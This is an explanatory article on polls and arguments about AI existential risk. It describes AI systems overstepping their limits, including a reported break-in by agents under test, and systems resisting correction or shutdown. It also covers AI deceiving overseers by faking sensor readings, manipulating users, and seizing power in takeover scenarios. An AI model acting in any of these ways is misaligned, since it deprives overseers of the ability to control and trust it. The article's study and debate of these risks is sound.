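# Surveys of arguments for AI existential risk: which reasons persuade people, and how to measure their force

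## What these surveys ask, and what it means for an argument to have force

An existential risk from artificial intelligence is a risk that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. AI researchers have disagreed for years about how large the risk is, and some doubt that it exists. Since 2022, researchers and campaigners have also studied which arguments for the risk people find persuasive. They have tested arguments on the public and on AI researchers in polls, focus groups, interviews and experiments. Their results are hard to compare, partly because the studies often measured different things.

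Definitions of existential risk differ on borderline cases. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes developments that would "drastically limit human influence over the long-run future". Under that wording, a future in which people survive but decide nothing of consequence counts as a catastrophe, whereas a survey that asks only about extinction leaves it out.

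A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or severe disempowerment. The number means little unless we know which outcomes and time period the question covered. The same person could, without contradiction, answer 5% for extinction within thirty years and 20% for extinction or disempowerment at any date.

Several surveys ask whether people agree with a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, instead of asking for a probability. The one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, is that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It is convenient as a survey item because it is short and easy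 to agree or disagree with. However, it is a claim about priorities and contains no argument. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 60% can both agree with it, so a question about agreement might record no change if an argument moved someone from the lower figure to the higher.

### Arguments, scenarios and objections

In these surveys, an argument is a line of reasoning from premises to the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk. The AI Impacts list has ten. One of them, the "second species" argument, is roughly that humans dominate other animals because humans think and coordinate better, AI will do both better than humans, and so AI will dominate humans.

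A scenario is a course of events, for instance one in which firms and governments hand over decisions to software year by year until nobody can take them back. Arguments and scenarios do not correspond one to one. AI Impacts warns that several of the ten arguments use different concepts to describe the same path to the same catastrophe, and readers may disagree about which of them count as one argument. The argument from expert opinion has no scenario. Its premise is that the people best placed to judge often give extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability, and it would work the same way whatever scenario those people had in mind.

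Some objections attack a premise or a step in an argument. Against the second species argument, Grace and her co-authors point out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and have not obviously come to dominate them. If the objection succeeds, it removes one reason for believing the conclusion without affecting the other nine. Another kind of objection is that an argument proves too much. For example, the worry that people with very different values might use AI to remake the world applies to anything that gives people more power. The AI Impacts list includes such objections beside each argument, so someone who reads a full entry is judging something different from a respondent who sees only the premises.

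### Why anyone polls arguments one at a time

Earlier surveys mostly measured how large respondents thought the risk was. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely the long-run effects of "high level machine intelligence" were to be good or bad, including outcomes as bad as human extinction. A researcher who answered 10% might have been thinking of systems with goals of their own, of engineered diseases, or simply of what respected colleagues believe, and we can't tell which from the figure.

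Polls of the public have this gap too, though some narrow it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) or autonomous AI agents doing the harm (33%). That sorts people by who they think will do the damage, but not by why they expect any. A campaigner choosing a message, or a sceptic choosing which claim to answer, would want to know their reasons.

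In 2024, AI Impacts asked people about the arguments directly. It published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* as a blog post with a reader poll for each argument, and it also put arguments to about 570 Americans. Comments under the post showed a problem with the polls. One reader complained that they did not separate "existential risk is possible" from "is likely". This reader had voted on likelihood and so had often voted no, even though the argument from expert opinion cites probabilities of 5% or less. Another thought that none of the ten dangers was existential but that every one could do harm. A "no" from either reader would be a poor guide to whether the argument had made an impression on them.

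### Five meanings of "force"

Someone who calls the second species argument strong could mean that it is sound, in that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Most premises in this debate are predictions, so in practice soundness is a matter of how far a careful person should raise her estimate of the risk after hearing them. Polls of the public cannot settle that. In *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, Talking Points Memo reported a Politico poll about AI and extinction but warned against treating majority opinion as a proxy for reality. That warning also applies to polls about arguments.

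It could also mean that people call the argument convincing when a researcher asks them to score it. Such a score is a compellingness rating. Or it could mean that the argument changes the probability people give, which is a belief shift. These two separate easily. A woman who already puts the risk at 80% may give an argument nine out of ten and not move, because she has known it for years. Her neighbour may find the same text irritating, give it a three, and still go from 1% to 3%. (Whether his two points are worth more than a step from 50% to 52% is a problem of its own, and odds handle it better than percentages do.)

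Surveys also ask which policies people support. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48% wanted a pause in AI development. That means at least about 15% saw that much risk but did not favour a pause. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but only 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. So at least 13% backed the standards without sharing the concern, presumably for other reasons. Such people could support a campaigner's policy even if an argument about extinction did not change their beliefs.

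The last meaning of force is that an argument makes people act, for example by voting on the issue, giving money, calling a politician or changing jobs. Surveys rarely observe any of this, and what people say they intend is a weak substitute. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, illustrated the gap between concern and action in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He said that people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everybody, but that there was nothing he could do to control AI. To make him act, an argument would have to give him something he could do, whatever its effect on his p(doom).

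### Belief and priority in the polls of 2026

The clearest evidence that people can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without making it a top issue is a poll by the online magazine The Argument, which questioned 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

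If 27% of voters think AI will probably end humanity, and 25% think so but don't rank AI among their top two issues, then only about 2% do both, or roughly one believer in fourteen. Another 4% or so ranked AI in their top two without calling extinction likely, which is about one in eighteen of the remaining voters. With figures this rounded, the two rates are hard to tell apart. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had little bearing on whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue.

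Still, "don't care" is too strong. The poll asked for voters' top two issues from a list that included prices and health care, so it would miss a voter who ranked AI third. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggest that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. That is plausible, but a single poll cannot test it.

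Newer figures on belief come from a poll that ABC News ran jointly with the Washington Post and Ipsos. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) appeared with the poll on 21 October, and The Pulse of NH's article of the same title gives the results. The table lists the poll's extinction question alongside those of the earlier polls.

| Source | Date and respondents | Answer | Share |
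|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026, registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Blaze Media, for Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026, adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| | | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| | | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, adults | Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
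| | | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| The Pulse of NH, for ABC, the Post and Ipsos | Published 21 October 2026, adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

A headline about these answers could use a figure anywhere from 17% to 73%. Politico's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That is a fair account of the answers, but it would be just as fair to report that 17% think it almost certain.

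The October figure of 33% is the closest match to The Argument's 27%, but the two do not make a trend. One poll sampled adults and the other registered voters. The wording also differs more than it seems to, because most people would call a one-in-ten chance of extinction a high risk but would not call it likely. Many more October respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) and of the loss of many jobs (65%).

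To measure change over time, the same pollster has to repeat the same question. YouGov has done this, and *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The arguments were available to both groups throughout, so their soundness cannot account for the difference. Something else, such as trusted messengers, party cues or what people happened to read, must explain much of it.

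Responses outside the United States are similar, perhaps slightly less worried. Politico's pollster, Public First, asked the question in six countries. An average of 12% thought humanity will almost certainly be destroyed, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report.

Pollsters use the word salience for how high people rank an issue among their concerns, whatever they believe about it. People treat AI as urgent when asked about it alone, but rank it lower when it competes with other issues. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. On the eve of the midterm elections of 3 November, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026)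 cited an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well above AI.

Some results point the other way. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, a second-hand summary, reports that AI regulation ranked just behind immigration and gasoline prices in a September Emerson poll. It also mentions a Pew survey in which voters named issues unprompted. Government ethics came second with only 9%, so AI cannot have drawn more than that. In Chapman University's annual survey of fears, from the spring, harm from AI to the political process came third and harm to the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Those are fears about institutions and money, however, and people can fear many things without basing their vote on any of them. None of the autumn results provides a newer figure for the question on which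 The Argument reported 6%.

### How the studies work

Studies of the arguments themselves use several designs. In a one-argument poll, each respondent reads a single argument and then answers a question about the risk. Forced-choice tests make people choose between messages. In the most common version, maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), they pick the best and worst messages from each of a series of small sets. In focus groups, participants discuss messages, and in dial tests, they turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen. Other researchers question an audience before and after a talk, an article or a debate. Some survey or interview AI researchers, and some ask people to give their reasons in their own words.

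The better experiments often use three devices. One is to ask a question both before and after people read an argument. Suppose a hundred people give an average p(doom) of 10% before reading and 14% after, a belief shift of four percentage points. Some of that shift may have nothing to do with the argument. People who answer the same question twice in ten minutes may think harder the second time. They may also guess that the researcher wants a change and provide one, which psychologists call a demand effect.

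Researchers use a control group to estimate how much of the movement would have happened anyway. Its members answer the same two questions, but in between they read something that gives them no reason to change their minds. Sometimes this is a control argument, an irrelevant text presented as if it were an argument. If the control group goes from 10% to 13%, the real argument accounts for one of the four points.

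This comparison needs two groups that were alike to begin with. If respondents chose their own reading, those who picked the text about AI might be the ones already inclined to worry. Assigning the texts at random prevents this by spreading age, politics and prior belief evenly across the groups on average. In small samples, such as two groups of fifty, a gap of a point or two can still easily be luck. Randomisation also allows a researcher to drop the first question and compare only the final answers. Respondents then feel no pull to stay consistent with their earlier answer, but the comparison is usually noisier because people's initial views vary widely and the researcher no longer knows what they were.

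## Arguments that AI systems would take control from humans

Researchers need written versions of arguments to test them on people, and the best-known collection is the list of ten that AI Impacts published in August 2024. The list grew out of an essay by its main author, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). In it, Grace set out the usual argument for existential risk as she knew it from conversations and reading, then discussed the gaps she saw. She meant the essay as preparation for a set of reference pages on the arguments and the objections to them.

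In an early draft of its list, AI Impacts called one argument "competent malign agents" and didn't include evidence from opinion. In the published version, it renamed the argument "competent non-aligned agents" and added an argument from expert opinion at the end. The new name is more accurate because the argument doesn't require the systems to wish anyone harm.

AI Impacts notes that several arguments share a scenario and warns that they often don't use independent evidence. A reader who finds three of them convincing may have only one reason for concern. Some of the boundaries between arguments are also editorial choices. In *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) describe a strong version of the claim that large changes bring large risks. In that version, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs well across as wide a range of tasks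 as humans do, would leave humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. They classify this version separately as the second species argument.

For most of the arguments, the list names people who have made them. These attributions are uncertain. Young gave an 80% chance that each person had endorsed the argument in question, and AI Impacts adds in the blog version that someone may endorse one argument but think another is stronger. A few people are listed more than once. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), appears under agents and second species. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, appears under agents and loss of control through inferiority.

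In those three arguments, AI systems end up in charge because they are better than humans at something. The other seven arguments cover topics from dangerous technologies to expert opinion.

### Competent non-aligned agents

An agent, here, is a system that pursues goals on its own. The short form of the argument is:

1. Humans will build AI systems that are agents.
2. Humans won't work out how to give such systems goals that are compatible with human welfare and values.
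3. Developers will build or select the systems for competence, so the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. So AI systems will mostly control the future, and they will steer it in ways that are bad for humans.

The four-line summary states its conclusion without a "probably". The full page behind it, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, concludes that a future as bad as extinction is likely "by default", but cautions that it isn't clear how likely the premises are. It also explicitly assumes that humanity will at some point build AI at least as capable as any human at nearly every task, and that nobody will make any further special effort to reduce the risk. Someone who expects a lot of successful safety work could therefore accept the whole argument and still have a low p(doom). A respondent who sees only the summary might reject the argument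 for sounding too certain.

The main reason to expect agents is that they would be worth money. Grace explains that a system that isn't an agent may do almost the same thinking, but a person still has to look at the objective, decide on the steps and ask for each one, whereas an agent automates that part too. Training could also produce agents that nobody intended. A more theoretical reason is that a system with inconsistent preferences has some incentive to make them consistent, and so to become more of an agent over time. Grace doubts that this works reliably. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences are circular, and they stay circular if the system decides to value oranges and pears equally.

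The argument that AI systems would have bad goals starts with how hard it is to specify good ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat. The paper also describes Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping its present goals. A system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction, because switching it off or changing its goal would stop it from achieving the one it has.

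AI systems with bad goals can also be profitable, at least for a while. AI Impacts gives the example of an advanced AI whose only objective is to increase a company's revenue. The company might profit from it for years before the system had enough resources and influence to do serious harm. Even if developers could give systems exactly the goals they chose, different developers would choose different goals, and the systems that spread most widely might not be the safest.

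People who make this argument describe different ways humans could lose control. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the first superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. It has a decisive lead over everyone else, could have almost any final goal, and has reason to acquire resources without limit. Humans depend on many of those resources and are themselves made of usable atoms, so extinction could follow quickly. Christiano's stereotypical bad case, in a 2021 passage that AI Impacts quotes, is more gradual. An AI pursues paperclips, humanity pursues human flourishing, and the future is a compromise that gets worse for humans the more competent the AI is.

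The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument into smaller steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His six premises, all about the period up to 2070, are roughly these:

1. Building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, whose goals fit what humans want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
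4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in ways that matter.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost its power entirely.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each of the six premises a rough probability. Someone who gave every premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance that all six are true at only about 26%.

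### Whether the goals would be bad

The argument depends mostly on its premise about goals. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher's reply to the list, readily accepts that humans will build agents. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a well-known critic of talk about existential risk, disputes the premise about goals. Swoboda and colleagues quote an April 2024 interview in which she said she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong.

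Grace gives a more detailed version of the worry, starting with the range of things "goal" can mean. At one extreme is a utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the action it expects to score best on a fixed measure of outcomes. Such an agent can usually find a use for almost anything, so it comes into conflict with everyone else. A person who wants all things to be red and a person who wants all things to be cubes could settle for red cubes, but if energy is short, they will compete for it. At the other extreme is a thermostat. Grace imagines a household robot somewhere in between, which runs on a huge number of if-then rules. It could tidy a house reliably without ever searching for new ways to get houses tidied, and it would have no tendency to turn into a maximiser. If maximisers are hard to use without causing damage, customers have a reason to buy something more like the robot,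 much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that whether a rule-following system is good enough depends on how hard the task is. Such a system may be able to drive a car across town. But a system that reliably does something nobody can currently do has to find methods nobody has thought of, and many of those methods involve gathering resources or manipulating people. This is a good reply if customers ask for such things and leave the method to the system, but it is weaker if people split hard problems into pieces and check each piece, as they do in most large projects now.

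Grace also thinks that AI goals could be close enough to human ones. People's values differ, she argues, so "human values" covers a range. A future run according to an AI's values within that range would be no worse, on average, than one run according to another person's values. She adds that machine learning is good at this kind of approximation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that value is fragile. If just one ingredient were left out, such as boredom, the ideal future might be the same perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that someone writing down human values from memory might make this mistake, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but systems that learn from large numbers of photographs hardly ever leave it out.

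Language models have strengthened this objection. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually tell what a person would want in a given situation, and why. Anyone who thought the main obstacle was explaining human values to a machine should now be less worried.

But Jenner and Treutlein point out that a system might know people would object to what it is doing and do it anyway. Its understanding of what people value helps only if developers can make it act on that understanding, instead of on whatever its training happened to reward. They also expect the errors to be concentrated in the cases that people can't check. Their main example is a system that tampers with the sensors its overseers rely on. If the overseers reward it whenever things look fine, keeping things safe and faking the sensor readings earn the same reward. The system's goal could match the intended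 one in every ordinary situation and still be completely wrong when the system is able to fake the readings.

This seems to be the crux, and a language model's good answers to moral questions don't resolve it. Grace accepts part of the point. She writes that if training can produce a system that pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue others, its values might be nothing like the ones its developers were aiming for. She is more hopeful about systems with short-term goals, since a player who cares only about her current timed chess game has no reason to spend the time building up resources. Jenner and Treutlein reply that goals spanning a few years are dangerous enough if an AI could take over the world within one year.

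Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of these premises more than others. In 2022 Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output, and companies could easily avoid building agents. Companies now sell agents for many kinds of work, so the premise that humans will build them needs little further support. The premise about goals is less settled. Agents sometimes go beyond their authorised scope, as in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Such cases are good evidence that developers can't yet make capable agents stay reliably within set limits, but much weaker evidence that the agents have lasting aims of their own, because an agent might overstep only to finish its task. The break-in is also very far from showing that AI systems could take control of the future.

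### Whether ability would be enough

AI systems with bad goals would still need to be able to take control. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, and Grace thinks AI systems may be short of all of these. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Humans will also have AI tools of their own. An autonomous system that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the software of late 2022. Grace also argues that, for nearly any goal, taking over the world would take far too much effort to be worthwhile, even if it helped a little.

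Jenner and Treutlein avoid most of this by arguing that companies will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower everybody, not that the first system slightly better than a human could do so. This is more plausible, although human defences would be improving over the same years, and the outcome depends on whether the systems or the defences improve faster.

Grace's most general objection is that the same argument could be made about corporations. They pursue goals that don't match human welfare very well, and they can do things far beyond any individual. Yet hardly anyone thinks corporations will end humanity, so if the argument applies to them equally well, it must be missing something.

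Jenner and Treutlein think a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than everyone else combined, because it contains only a small share of humanity and its people only partly agree on what they want and are hard to coordinate. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that the governments of the United States and China are a better guide to what the most powerful AI systems might do, because they are much more powerful than any company. This comparison is less reassuring, since governments have fought world wars and built nuclear arsenals.

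Grace's objection keeps some force even if these replies succeed. The reply about scale depends on AI systems becoming far more capable than any organisation of people, a premise that the four-line version of the argument leaves out. Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### The second species argument

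The second species argument makes the premise about ability more vivid by pointing to something that has already happened:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans have superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. So if another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

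AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects earlier statements of the argument. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls it the gorilla problem because gorillas have no say in a world run by more intelligent creatures, and humans might be building their own successors. In 2015 Bostrom asked why chimpanzees had never flicked humanity's off switch, and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, as a superintelligence would. Carlsmith calls the second species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk and likes it as an aid to intuition, but says it is very far from airtight.

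The argument depends on the link between ability and dominance. One objection is that elephants have more cognitive ability than insects but have not dominated them. (The insects are beetles in the list, moths on the argument's own page and gnats in Grace's 2022 essay.) Another objection is that "cognitive ability" is too broad a term to predict anything. A calculator is better at sums than any human but does not dominate humans. A defender can reply that neither elephants nor calculators have the kind of ability that matters, which is the ability to make plans, build technology and work together in large numbers. That reply is fair, but it gives up the simpler claim that more intelligent creatures dominate less intelligent ones.

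A more serious objection is that human power comes mainly from society rather than individual intellect. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. He can do this because people have shared and stored discoveries over thousands of years, and because markets, banks and communications let millions of them cooperate. Building the atomic bomb likewise took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So we shouldn't expect an AI that is somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society.

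This objection weakens the case for a sudden takeover by a single machine more than it weakens the argument as a whole. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating with each other. If human dominance comes from shared knowledge and cooperation, those are the advantages to worry about. The list's wording allows for this because it mentions coordination, but the argument's own page mentions only cognitive abilities. Part of the objection still stands, because a person's power also depends on what society lets her do, and humans could refuse to let AI systems own property, hold office or keep what they earn.

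The list also includes the objection that powerful countries don't wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. How much this matters depends on the definition of existential risk. The objection gives a reason to doubt that a gap in power leads to extinction, but less reason to doubt that it leads to a permanent loss of control, because the people of a colony could survive without ever regaining independence, just as gorillas survive while humans control their fate.

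The argument gives no reason why the new species would try to dominate anyone. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, came close to giving one in 2017, when he wrote that two species will conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* objects that AI systems may not want what humans want. It argues that natural selection gave humans a drive to survive and reproduce, and with it an incentive to control the world, but that the systems people build need not share that drive.

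The AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that the drive matters. In his six-part report *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he writes that intelligence would have got humans nowhere without a relentless drive to survive and thrive. His version of the argument therefore adds the missing premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals; by default, those goals will conflict with what humans want; and such agents would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

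Ngo also ranked the premises by how confident he was in each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was most confident that AIs will become much more intelligent than humans, then that misaligned agents would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned. He was least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals, a premise that the short version leaves out. People who find the species comparison compelling may assume this premise without noticing, since every dominant species they know of has a strong drive to survive.

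With the goals added, the species comparison is close to the argument about competent agents, but it adds a precedent, which that argument lacks. Ngo thinks it deserves attention even from people who doubt it, and borrows an analogy from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land some time in the next century, we might doubt the message, and doubt that the aliens were hostile, and still prepare very carefully. But Ngo warns against applying this reasoning when the probability of catastrophe is far below 1%, because a figure that low would suggest that the arguments are confused and that people should sort out the confusion first.

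### Losing control without a takeover

When Henry VI became king of England, he was a baby. The AI Impacts list uses his coronation to illustrate loss of control through inferiority. A child king may hold all the official power and still be unable to act in his own interests, because his advisers are so much more competent than he is. The argument is:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
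2. So people will probably hand most decisions over to them.
3. Humans will lose control of the future once AI systems are making most of the decisions.
4. A future that humans don't control will probably go badly for them.

Christiano wrote in 2014 that it gets harder for people to control the world directly when machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* adds that the machines' advantage could be cost or speed as well as quality of thought. A company might well hand a decision to a system with slightly worse judgment than its managers if the system costs a hundredth as much.

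That page adds a premise, omitted from the shorter list, that AI systems will be able to manipulate situations so that they also get to make decisions nobody meant to give them. Ngo described a similar scenario, in which AI assistants emotionally manipulate their users and take on more and more responsibility until they are effectively running large corporations. This premise makes the argument more like the one about competent agents, because the systems need some goal that makes manipulation worthwhile. Without it, the argument doesn't require any system to seek power. *Ten counter-arguments* calls the inferiority argument largely a rehash of the second species argument, but that overlooks the version in which people give control away.

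The step from making decisions to having control needs the most scrutiny. Software already makes many decisions, and its owners don't seem to lose power as a result. A driver who lets a navigation app choose the route still decides where to go. AI Impacts also points out that companies are more competent than individuals, who cope by taking their business elsewhere when a company treats them badly. Customers could do the same with AI systems.

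Ajeya Cotra, an analyst of AI risk, has an analogy that works as a reply, although she used it to describe the problem of training systems much smarter than their trainers. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no adult he can trust, and has to hire someone to run it until he grows up. Some of the many applicants are after the money. He can hold interviews, arrange work trials and ask for references, but a dishonest candidate who is clever enough will do well in all of these. Competition between candidates protects him only if he can tell which of them are good. A driver finds out within the hour whether the app chose a sensible route, but it takes longer to find out whether an AI system gave good advice on a pension fund or a defence policy, and by then the people who could have judged the advice for themselves may have retired.

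Distrust might slow the transfer of control to AI systems. Grace argues that even a perfectly well-behaved system is a worse employee if nobody can verify that it is well-behaved, so people may prefer humans with simpler tools wherever trust matters. A comment under *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* explains why this might not last. Suppose a board insists that its chief executive consult an AI adviser. Whenever she overrules it and turns out to be wrong, the shareholders, who care only about results, trust the adviser a little more. A company that refused to rely on its adviser would fall behind its competitors. People could lose control this way without anybody deciding to give it up.

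The essay itself raises a more basic doubt about whether humanity controls the future now. It describes a mess of conflicting incentives that nobody is steering, and suggests that well-designed AI might even help people to steer it. This is a problem for the premise as it stands, because people can't lose control they never had. A weaker premise would avoid this problem, since owners, voters and regulators can reverse some decisions they dislike, and they could lose that ability.

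The spread of AI agents through ordinary businesses since 2025 supports the premise that people will delegate to AI systems, but it doesn't yet show that people have lost control. To judge that, one would need to know how often people check or overrule the systems, and whether they could still manage without them. Agents that exceed their authorised scope matter less to this argument than to the argument about competent agents, because people could lose control by delegating even if every system stayed within its instructions.

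The least developed premise is that a future outside human control would be bad. If machines made most decisions, they might make them well and in people's interests. That possibility hardly matters under AI Impacts' broad definition of existential risk. But in a survey that asks only about extinction, a respondent could accept that humans will hand over every important decision, expect to be comfortable afterwards, and answer no.

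## Arguments from misuse, speed, competition, opacity and expert opinion

The remaining seven arguments on the AI Impacts list don't depend on AI systems taking control from anyone. In four of them, AI adds to the danger of things people already do: inventing weapons, pursuing ideals, reacting to events and competing. The other three, from black boxes, large impacts and expert opinion, give reasons to expect trouble without describing how it would come about.

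### Catastrophic tools

The argument from catastrophic tools covers most of what people call misuse, although an accident with a dangerous invention would also count:

1. Some technologies other than AI would pose a risk to humanity if somebody developed them.
2. AI will greatly speed up the development of harmful technologies.
3. AI will greatly widen access to them.
4. So AI development poses an existential risk.

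AI Impacts uses the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If AI greatly increases the world's research effort, several equally dangerous discoveries could arrive close together, before people have learned to manage any of them.

The claims about faster development and wider access could each be true without the other. If AI helps only experts in the best-equipped laboratories, the world might get a new kind of weapon decades early, but few people would be able to make it. If AI instead only explains existing knowledge to anyone who asks, it would create no new weapons, but more people could make existing ones, and a few of them might want to kill at random. Treaties and deterrence, which restrain governments to some extent, would do very little to stop such people.

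Researchers have tested the claim about access most directly in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks either with help from language models or with the internet alone. About 5% of the people with a model completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others. The group with models did slightly better on most individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences.

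This trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because only about four people finished in one group and five in the other, and a trial with so few successes can easily miss a moderate effect. The models are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

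Developers' own assessments are more worrying, but they concern different users. In its June 2026 system card, a safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to cause harm, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can't easily check either judgment. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* says that Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. These attempts show that some people want such help, but not that they got any.

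*Argument for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) quotes an earlier assessment that the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI helped people obtain pathogens more than the internet did. That still fits the trial for novices, but it looks out of date for skilled and well-funded groups if Anthropic's judgment is right. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI has helped scientists design new viruses, which gives some support to the more general claim that AI speeds up development.

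AI Impacts lists the objection that developing a terrible technology doesn't make its use likely. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. How reassuring this is depends on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of a weapon independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in a given year. With nine holders, the chance that at least one uses it that year is about 0.9%. With a thousand, it is about 63%. So the objection is fairly strong if AI only speeds up development by a few governments, but weak if it gives many more people access. Another of its objections is that weapons capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. AI could also speed up the development of vaccines and detection systems, though it is hard to say whether those would be ready in time.

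### Mass harm and extinction

Killing a very large number of people is much easier than killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about civilisation as a whole. People live far apart, some of them depend little on modern infrastructure, and some could adapt after today's institutions had gone. A process that destroyed those institutions would need an additional mechanism to eliminate every survivor. (The paper also notes that extinction could happen without civilisation collapsing as a separate stage.)

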